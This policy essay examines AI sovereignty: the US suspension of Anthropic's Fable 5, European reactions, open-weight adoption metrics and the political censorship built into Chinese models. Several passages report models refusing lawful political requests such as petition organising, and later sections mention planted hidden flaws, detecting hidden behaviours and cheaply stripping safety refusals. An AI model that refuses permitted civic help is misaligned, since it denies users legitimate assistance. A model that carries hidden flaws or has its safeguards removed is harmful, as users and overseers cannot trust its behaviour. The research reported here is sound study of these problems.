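On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day, just under three weeks after losing it. Anthropic had already trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. In return for the government lifting the controls, the company agreed to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls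 on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under those terms, Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant misuse and to show them its threat reports before publication. It was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This monitoring is possible only because customers' requests pass through Anthropic. There are good safety reasons for it, and it falls far short of giving the government everyone's conversations.

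### Europe's reaction

The order made no exception for allies. Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations cut off, although ENISA was still negotiating for access to Mythos days earlier. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. The European Commission raised the matter with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own.

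G7 leaders, meeting at Évian in France that week, discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners" keep using restricted American models, as Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports. Later in June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he returned without one.

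Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson from the order, which he sees as a hasty response to a reported security problem. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting down one of its most profitable companies. He still wants Washington to guarantee access, because the fear of losing it, justified or not, makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive just as Europe has become warier of Chinese technology. American officials applied the same reasoning to chips in 2025, when they relaxed limits on Nvidia's sales to China on the grounds that the limits would hand the market to Huawei.

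Reiners is probably right about the motive, but a ministry that loses a service has the same problem whether or not its supplier's government meant to coerce it. The order also showed that such a decision could take effect within hours. It is reasonable to plan for a sudden loss of service, even if deliberate coercion of allies remains unlikely.

### Whether customers moved to open models

The closest thing to a measurement is the *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) from Vercel, an American company that routes requests from other companies' software to AI models. Open-weight models handled 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens in June, up from 11 per cent in April. It is unclear how much of this rise was due to the suspension, because the comparison starts two months before it. A cheaper competitor, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also became available through Vercel in the same weeks. It launched there on 16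 June at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8, and its daily use grew roughly fiftyfold by the end of the month.

Spending shifted much less. Open-weight models accounted for under 4 per cent of it in June, and Anthropic's share was 61 per cent, about the same as in April. Many customers who lost Fable could return to Opus 4.8. The figures also don't separate European from American customers, so they can't show that Europeans left because they feared Washington.

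Vercel's 29 per cent counts only tokens that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai served themselves, so these customers were using open-weight models hosted by Chinese companies. If they moved because one government could cut them off, the Chinese government could then do the same. They would still have a better alternative than Fable's customers had, because other companies can host the same models.

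### What a downloaded model still needs

A country that keeps a copy of a model on its own servers is protected if the maker's state cuts off access to that model. The country still needs several other things, only some of which that state controls.

A country that downloads a model still depends on its maker mainly for new versions. A model contains little information about events after its training, and competitors overtake it within months. If the maker, or Chinese officials under Announcement No. 48, withheld a successor, the user's loss would be the difference between that successor and the best model available from anyone else.

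**Security fixes** for the software that runs a model, such as the open-source program vLLM, come from contributors in many countries, and anyone can install them. A flaw in the model's weights is harder to fix because there is no single faulty line to correct. Somebody has to train the model further and then check that nothing else has broken. A capable user can do this, but a small ministry would probably wait for the maker to do it.

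Software tools create little dependence on China, since most Chinese models accept requests in OpenAI's format. Users' own work is harder to move to another model. Engineers write instructions and tests to suit a particular model's behavior, and a small add-on file from fine-tuning works only with the model it was trained on. Engineers can reuse the training examples, but they have to repeat the training.

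Hosting and chips often come from the United States. A European agency that runs Qwen in an Amazon data centre is therefore more exposed to Washington than to Beijing in daily use, because US law covers the company that holds its data. If Washington restricted the supply of chips, an agency that owns its chips could keep using them, so the restrictions would mainly limit its ability to add or replace them.

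Chinese developers may gain a more lasting advantage from staff trained on their models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models researchers choose for their studies. In papers that used a single family of models, Qwen accounted for 49.9 per cent of the open-weight choices and Chinese models together for 60.5 per cent. Counting closed models too, Qwen appeared in 22 per cent of these papers and Google's Gemma in 1.9 per cent. Students who learn on Qwen may well choose it again at work, but most of what they learn applies to other models, so their preference is more a habit than a dependence.

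### How widely countries use the models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American models 723 million and the European models 163 million. Chinese models had passed American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

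These numbers can overstate how many people download a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts each request for a particular file in a model's folder, by default a short settings file, as one download, including requests that only ask for information about the file. A program that checks every morning whether a model has changed can therefore add 365 downloads a year without fetching the weights. The public figures also count repeated requests from the same user separately.

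Automated testing further inflates download counts. Whenever vLLM's developers change their program, their system loads OPT-125M, a tiny model that Meta published in 2022, to check that it still works. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites OPT-125M as an example of a model with many downloads and very little real use.

Download counts barely reflect other uses. Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day but could have required only one download. Cloud companies serve many customers from their own copies, and people in China can use ModelScope, a platform run by Alibaba.

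The two errors don't cancel out, because repeated automatic requests mostly inflate the figures for small models, while private copies hide the use of large ones that run in data centres. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models from Alibaba had as many downloads as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The download figures therefore probably overstate Alibaba's strength in serious business use and understate Moonshot's.

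Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to remove many repeat downloads. They counted each user at most once a day per model, and included only models less than a year old. By this count, China's lead almost disappeared. Its developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. More than half of downloads were of models published by individuals and online communities. Many of these publishers had repackaged someone else's model, so some of their downloads were of Chinese or American weights. The study also included image and speech models and ended before Qwen's biggest gains. It doesn't contradict the later figures, but it shows how much the method affects the result.

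Derivatives are better evidence of real work than downloads, because someone has to train a model and upload the result. Chinese models were the base for 70 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. Their count excluded simple format conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer. Companies seldom publish the versions they train for their own use, so this measure mostly reflects researchers and hobbyists.

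Routing services such as OpenRouter, which let developers choose among hundreds of models, record actual use. By August 2026 Chinese models accounted for more than 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Fortune (2026), whereas American models had accounted for about 70 per cent a year earlier. In mid-July Chinese models processed 58 per cent of the tokens that American companies sent through the service. But Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because its customers are unusual. A company that uses only OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI directly, and would not appear in that data. Spending records from a broader group of businesses show a smaller change. Among customers of Ramp, an American company that handles business expenses, 6.1 per cent of those that pay for AI paid in July for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January,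 according to another article in Fortune (2026).

None of these measures shows which countries the users are in. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives estimates by country, but only for DeepSeek. It puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, with use in Africa two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft estimates overall AI use from data that its own products send back, adjusted for each country's population and devices. It doesn't explain how it calculated DeepSeek's share, and it sells competing products.

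Much of this use has little to do with open weights. Microsoft emphasises DeepSeek's free hosted chatbot, which was often the default on phones made by Chinese companies (agency report on ClickOrlando, 2026). In Belarus, Cuba and Russia, American services are restricted or hard to get. People there may depend on DeepSeek in the full sense, but this is because they lack alternatives and the chatbot runs on DeepSeek's servers.

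### A ministry with 10,000 users

Suppose a model saves 10,000 ministry employees two hours each a week, and an hour of their time is worth €40. On these invented figures, the model is worth €800,000 a week. The ministry can run an open-weight model on its own servers or on the maker's cloud, or use a closed model through hosted access.

In the first case, the maker's government orders a cut-off. If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, it loses nothing. If it uses the maker's cloud, it needs two weeks to move the same model elsewhere, which costs €1.6 million in lost time and €400,000 for the move. If it uses a closed model, it has to choose a different one, test it and rewrite its instructions, which takes six weeks and costs €4.8 million in lost time and €1.2 million for the work.

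Next, suppose the government only stops new versions from going abroad. Everything already in use keeps working, so the ministry can take half a year to change to a better model. During that time, each user misses out on an average of 15 minutes a week that a newer model would have saved, for a total loss of €2.6 million. Adapting to the replacement costs the same €1.2 million as before. Both amounts are the same whichever arrangement the ministry uses. For most customers, the Fable 5 order was closer to this scenario than to a full cut-off, because they lost a model that was three days old and kept the previous one.

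Finally, the model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The flaw does €50,000 of damage a week, and an outside researcher finds it after 20 weeks. The maker of the hosted model fixes it in one more week. The ministry needs four weeks to replace the version on the maker's cloud and eight to test and install a fixed one on its own servers.

| Event | Own servers | Maker's cloud | Hosted closed model |
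|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | €0 | €2.0 million | €6.0 million |
| End to new releases | €3.8 million | €3.8 million | €3.8 million |
| Hidden flaw | €1.4 million | €1.2 million | €1.05 million |

The last row assumes the flaw is an honest mistake. If the maker had planted it for its government, customers using the hosted model could not count on a quick repair. The maker could also make the hosted model misbehave for only one customer. This is harder with a published file, because everyone has the same one and anyone who finds the flaw can warn the rest.

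Running its own servers might cost the ministry €1 million a year more than hosted access. As insurance against a cut-off that would cost €6 million, this is worth paying for only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 17 per cent. A cheaper option is to spend €300,000 a year keeping a second model from another country tested and ready. The ministry might then lose only one working day, worth €160,000, in a cut-off, so this option is worth paying for if the yearly chance is above about 5 per cent.

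A threat gives a foreign government only as much leverage as the cost of ignoring it. Six million euros is €600 per user, which is a burden for a ministry but hardly a reason for a country to change its position on a treaty. The sum would be much larger if the order applied to every ministry, bank and hospital at once, because they would all compete for the same engineers and computing power, and six weeks might become many months. The threat is most serious where a whole country relies on one hosted service and few organisations have a backup.

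### Whether free models lock countries in

If the House chairs are right to compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, companies that adopt a free model would come to depend on it. They would build products on it, train staff to use it and stop paying for alternatives, and by the time the Chinese government made demands, switching would be too expensive.

The counterargument is that a model in a common file format, behind a common kind of interface, is among the easiest products to replace, because switching requires no work on physical equipment such as phone masts. Experience so far mostly supports this. Meta's Llama handled 37.4 per cent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. By August it had dropped out of the monthly top ten, and Lambert and Brand's data cover nothing below that. DeepSeek's share reached about three quarters in June 2025 but fell to 31.1 per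 cent by January 2026. By then, a model that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2 per cent.

OpenRouter's usage data overstates how easy it is to leave a model, because its customers chose a service designed for switching between models. People who train their own versions switch more slowly. Llama was still the base for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, although Meta had released little for a year. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take up to six months. Switching can be slow, but a company can keep running the old model in the meantime, which it couldn't do after losing access to a hosted one.

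The better argument for lock-in is that users come to depend on one country's models, rather than one company's. Most of the developers who left Llama and then DeepSeek went to other Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Being able to switch easily among these five would not protect users if Beijing stopped all of them from publishing models.

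Even then, users would keep the models they had and could look elsewhere for the next one. Some alternatives are already popular. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as any other model of its size. For translation, summaries and customer support, a user could probably switch to an American or European model with little loss. Programmers who need the strongest open-weight model would lose more, and their loss would grow as long as Chinese models stayed ahead.

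## Which behavioural defaults the weights carry, and how long they last

A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers can keep using it if Alibaba cuts off access, but its staff still get the answers that Alibaba trained into the model. Behavioural defaults like these could give the developer's home state influence even over users who don't depend on it. If the ministry dropped Qwen after a year, its staff would still have read a year of Qwen's answers about Taiwan.

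Defaults come in four kinds:

- Political answers and refusals concern governments, leaders and disputed history.
- Cultural values show up in ordinary advice, for example on whether a student choosing a career should put her own wishes or her parents' first.
- Safety refusals keep a model from helping with things like weapons or cyberattacks.
- Language and style include the language a model falls back on, how formal it is and which words it overuses.

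Arguments about Chinese influence nearly always concern political answers, which researchers have also studied closely.

### How a default gets into a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody chooses the model's opinions at this stage, and it tends to reproduce the most common way of describing a subject in that text. A government that publishes its own phrasing widely online and deletes its critics' writing can therefore bias models it has no authority over.

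*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this process for China. The study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for wording from about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another 199,000 articles from an official study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched. That was only 1.64 per cent of the total, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of the material by blocking official websites.

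To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, on some of the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The change carried over most strongly to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

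*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) describes a version of the problem that predates chatbots. In one example, a headline was about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A program based on Chinese Wikipedia labelled it positive, while one based on Baidu's encyclopedia labelled it negative. Programs like these also sort news and suggest words in apps that have nothing to do with politics.

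After this first stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Most refusals come from this later training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives evidence of this for Qwen2.5. The researchers took the version from before the later training and trained it to reproduce the finished model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The match then held on other subjects but broke down on topics that are politically sensitive in China. When they repeated the procedure with Llama 2, the match held on these topics too. Alibaba's later training evidently treated these topics differently, although this method can't show what Alibaba intended.

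A hosted service can also add filters, which are separate programs that check the question before the model receives it or the answer before the user does. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how Baidu's Ernie Bot answered some questions by suggesting a change of topic and then erased the conversation. A downloaded model does not include these filters or any standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation.

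*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is present even in copies that people run themselves, so it doesn't sit entirely in the filters. The researchers collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered censorship in R1, after removing those that any of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these prompts. It produced a stock passage favourable to China in 97 per cent of cases and openly refused in the other 3 per cent. Because the researchers kept only prompts that had triggered censorship, these figures don't show how often an ordinary user would run into it.

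### What governments require of models

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed this registration in 2024.

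The technical standard behind the assessment requires a developer to have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model can refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. This second set has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail. That may be one reason R1 recites official positions much more often than it refuses.

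The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't apply to a company that only published weights for foreigners. But Alibaba and DeepSeek also serve the Chinese public, and training a second version for everyone else would cost money. Foreign users therefore get a model trained with Chinese rules in mind, although those rules don't apply to them. However, some companies do seem to adjust to their audience. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found a division between Chinese models aimed at users at home and those aimed at users abroad.

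The American government has tried to influence defaults through its purchases. In July 2025, on the day the government published the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out, which led critics to question how neutral it was. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

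This order applies only to companies that sell to the US government, while China's rules apply to any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. A supplier can also give federal customers a version with different instructions and leave its published weights unchanged. If American developers instead trained their main models to satisfy the order, its standard of neutrality would reach foreign users the same way China's content rules do.

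### How political answers differ

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM, an early model from Z.ai, 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

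The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious overall. ChatGLM was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that neither comparison proves the rules were the cause, since ChatGLM's university origins might also explain why it refused so little. Most of the nine models date from 2023.

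A newer experiment isolates the effect of China as a subject. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set the same activities in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Kimi gave them a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed them to official channels when they changed the cities to Chinese ones.

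| Developers | Refusals, set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Chinese models were also more likely to refuse when a request involved organising people (60 per cent) than when it only expressed an opinion (33 per cent). They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of a government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models went further, also refusing 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a service's filters as refusals, so a downloaded copy might refuse less often.

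The two studies differ on the effect of writing in Chinese. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, though the language mattered less than where the model came from. In Liu and colleagues' tests, setting a request in China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points when the request was written in English, but by only about 20 when it was written in Chinese. Evasive answers rose from 2 per cent of political replies in English to 23 per cent in Chinese. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because Pan and Xu searched short replies for standard phrases such as "sorry" and would have missed a long evasion. An auditor who tests only in English, or counts only refusals, will be misled.

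Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. Western and Russian models had gaps in their answers, as Chinese models did, and the gaps mostly suited the provider's domestic audience. Some models refused to answer and others left out important facts, but few did both.

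American models also apply some of the speech rules of countries their makers have no reason to please. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent requests from Australia asking ten models, most of them American, to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent about freer ones. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. It wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused all five against Xi Jinping, once on the grounds that such criticism could be illegal in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so a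 developer can avoid this behaviour.

Waight and colleagues also found that tone differed by language. They asked American models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in English and Chinese, and had another model judge which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. It picked the Chinese-language answer 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models tended to be to its government in that language. People who write in a country's language may think better of the country, so state media may not be the whole explanation. But the researchers' experiment with Llama 2 showed that scripted news has an effect of its own.

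These results weaken the case that a state needs open weights to spread its political views. Chinese state media reached GPT-4o and Claude through the web, without any Chinese company publishing a model. Someone who replaces Qwen with Llama gets fewer answers that follow the official Chinese position, but probably still some. Publishing weights also spreads the refusals and stock answers from later training, which are much stronger than the tilt that state media give to American models.

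### Cultural values, safety refusals and style

In the best-known test of models' cultural values, *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that their model's opinions resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries, and that translating a question into another language often did not bring the answer closer to the views of that language's speakers.

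The evidence that Chinese models have Chinese values is weak. In a 2025 test using Geert Hofstede's values survey, the answers from DeepSeek's V3 were close to those of American respondents and far from those of Chinese respondents, even when the questions were in Chinese. GPT-5 gave similar results. Chinese developers train on a lot of English text, and many have used answers from American models, which may explain the resemblance.

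Other tests do find an effect of language. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared how GPT and Baidu's Ernie answered in Chinese and in English. Both the American and the Chinese model put more weight on a person's ties to others and on the context of a situation when they answered in Chinese. A user in Nairobi who writes in English may therefore get much the same cultural assumptions from Qwen as from GPT.

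Safety refusals vary less between countries than political ones, because developers almost everywhere want their models to refuse help with things like bombs and child abuse images. Naseh and colleagues call this shared behaviour "global censorship". They found that an American model also refused about 83 per cent of an existing set of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, largely because the prompts asked for something harmful. Some refusals taken as evidence of Chinese political censorship may therefore be ordinary safety refusals.

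A model's language habits are easy to notice but are weak evidence of a state's views. When DeepSeek released R1, it acknowledged that it had optimised the model for Chinese and English, and that the model might reason and answer in English when a user wrote in another language. A Chinese company's model could therefore push speakers of smaller languages towards English.

### What survives further training and compression

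The most thorough public attempt to remove Chinese political defaults came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to answer censored questions. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages. According to Perplexity's own model card, *R1 1776*, the company then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples and found its mathematics and reasoning as good as before. A company with enough money and motivation could evidently change the model's political defaults without damaging its other abilities.

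Compressing the model can undo this repair. Companies often compress models to save memory, storing each number less precisely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues compared a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision with a copy compressed to 8 bits per number. The full-precision model described the Tiananmen protests, and the compressed one refused. Perplexity had for a time served the compressed version to paying customers. In *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, the AI researcher Sam Marks suggests that the retraining had made such delicate changes to the weights that rounding undid them. A company that checks a model only before compressing it could miss the problem.

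The 70-billion-parameter model started as Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek trained further on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that R1's political censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its answers in this way. Perplexity was therefore removing Chinese defaults from a model whose original weights were American.

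Training on a Chinese model's answers doesn't always transfer its censorship. CTGT, an American company that studies the inner workings of models, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It then asked both models 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that DeepSeek's scores on the two halves of the main political pairs differed by about 45 points on a 100-point scale. The models trained on its answers stayed within one point of their original scores.

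CTGT's result was less obvious than readers suggested when they objected that financial examples could hardly teach a model to censor Chinese history. In earlier experiments, a model had picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers alone, though only when teacher and student started from the same or very similar weights, which was not the case here. The result is good news for companies that use Chinese models to train American ones for a narrow task, but it doesn't show what would happen with a Chinese base model or with training examples that include politics.

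Most companies that build on Chinese weights never try to change the political answers, because their customers don't ask political questions. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, cites research by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. The project found that some foreign firms using a DeepSeek model had tried to remove its bias, not always successfully, while others had not tried. It also tested a chatbot for Ugandan languages built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Even after local training, the chatbot repeated Beijing's positions on China, and it also softened criticism of Uganda's government. The softened criticism is harder to attribute to Alibaba, because local training material or general caution could have the same effect. Testing a version built on Gemma with the same local data would help identify the cause.

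Safety refusals are less durable. People with the weights can remove most of them cheaply, as testers did with Z.ai's model. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken them by accident. If a government tried to export its idea of safe AI through a model's refusals, the users it most wanted to restrain would remove them.

### Translation and instructions

Translation can change a default without anyone intending it. Some services for smaller languages translate the user's question into English, send it to the model and translate the answer back. A Swahili speaker then gets the model's English behaviour, even if the model would have behaved differently in Swahili. This might remove the influence of media that a government publishes in its own language, but it would keep refusals and stock answers that also appear in English, as R1's do.

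A deployer can also give the model an instruction that applies to every conversation. Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models to answer like a person from a particular country. For the newer models, this brought the answers closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81 per cent of countries. Political refusals may be harder to change. In the discussion of CTGT's experiment, one user reported that a suitable instruction made DeepSeek V4 Pro discuss Tiananmen more than half the time. This single anecdote suggests that an instruction can weaken a political default without reliably removing it, and the deployer has to know about the default to try.

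### Whether defaults change people's minds

A default gives a state little influence if the model's answers don't change what people think. Several large experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions, at least for a while. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of factual claims, and the more persuasive setups also produced more false claims. In the groups the researchers contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

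Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who had supported the other side by around 10 points.

These chatbots had instructions to persuade, whereas a published model normally answers what the user asks. An experiment on writing assistants is closer to how a default works. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked about 2,600 people to write on subjects such as the death penalty. Some had an assistant that suggested sentence completions favouring one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, and most of them didn't notice the bias. Warning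 people about it did not reduce the effect. A slanted default could plausibly work the same way in a model that helps officials draft reports.

None of these experiments can show what happens over years of ordinary use. Participants had one short session on a subject the researchers chose, and nobody argued the other side. In daily life people also read newspapers and talk to colleagues, and many rarely ask a chatbot about politics. The effects of a default might fade amid these other influences, or they might build up as users get the same answer every week. Finding out would require a long trial that randomly assigns users to models that differ only in their political defaults.

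Refusals are even harder to study, because they give the user no content that researchers could compare with the user's opinions. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone made little difference, since most students didn't look for political news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, the students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and opinions changed. This suggests that refusals matter most to people who are already curious, and that removing refusals does little for everyone else.

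The clearest sign that ordinary use of models changes people is in how they speak. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin compared recordings of academic talks and podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", had become more common in people's speech. This influence reaches many people, but no government gains much from it.

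### A farming assistant in Kenya

Suppose a Kenyan company builds an assistant for maize farmers on Qwen. It runs the model in a Nairobi data centre and gives it guidance from Kenya's agricultural research service. Farmers ask in Swahili or English about armyworm, fertiliser and when to plant, and never about Taiwan.

The political defaults are still in the file, but no question triggers them. Supporters of the influence argument can reply that political rules sometimes block harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. But that question was about a place in China, and a question about armyworm in Nakuru seems unlikely to trigger the same rule.

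Other defaults will affect the farmers every day. If the model refuses to give a pesticide dose because the chemical is poisonous, a farmer may guess and spray too much. If its Swahili is poor, it may confuse two pests. It may also assume that one owner decides alone what to plant, when a family or a cooperative decides. The company can correct much of this with local documents and testing. If it doesn't, the farmers will get bad advice, but that advice won't move them closer to Beijing's views.

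China could gain commercially if the model favoured Chinese products. The company could check for this by asking Qwen and Google's Gemma the same 1,000 questions, with the same documents, and having Kenyan agronomists compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Even if Qwen kept recommending Chinese seed or tractors, that would be far from getting Kenya to accept a Chinese rule on AI.

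The case becomes harder if the farmers' questions turn political. Suppose a county delivers fake fertiliser and a farmer asks for help organising a petition. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused about a quarter of political requests set in a foreign democracy, while the American models refused none. A farmer using Qwen might therefore have more trouble getting help to protest against his own government. His request would have nothing to do with China, and he might attribute the refusal to the company or to his own government.

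## Whether adopting a country's models leads governments to accept its rules

The last premise of the influence argument is that heavy use of a country's models makes a government less likely to write AI rules that country dislikes. Kenya's government could run Qwen in every county office and still write rules that China dislikes. Zhang and Xu, the Chinese legal scholars who wrote about technology carrying rules, expect recipients to accept the rules "naturally". But officials still have to write or sign the rules, and they need a reason to do so.

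### Bargaining, technical fit and institutions

A government that adopts a country's models might accept its rules out of gratitude or because it wants something in return. Governments do trade votes for benefits. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average while it held a rotating seat on the Council. In *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (2013), Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China voted more like it at the United Nations.

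A government can influence another by threatening to withhold aid or trade, but it cannot withhold a model that has already been published. A government that adopts a Chinese model may still feel grateful to China, though it has less reason to, because a company released the model and China's rivals can use it too.

Chinese agreements sometimes contain political promises. Wang quotes the 2025–2027 action plan of the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, in which the African side upholds the one-China principle and offers "firm support" on China's core interests. These promises are not about AI rules. The forum also covers loans, trade and infrastructure, so it would be hard to attribute the promises to AI models.

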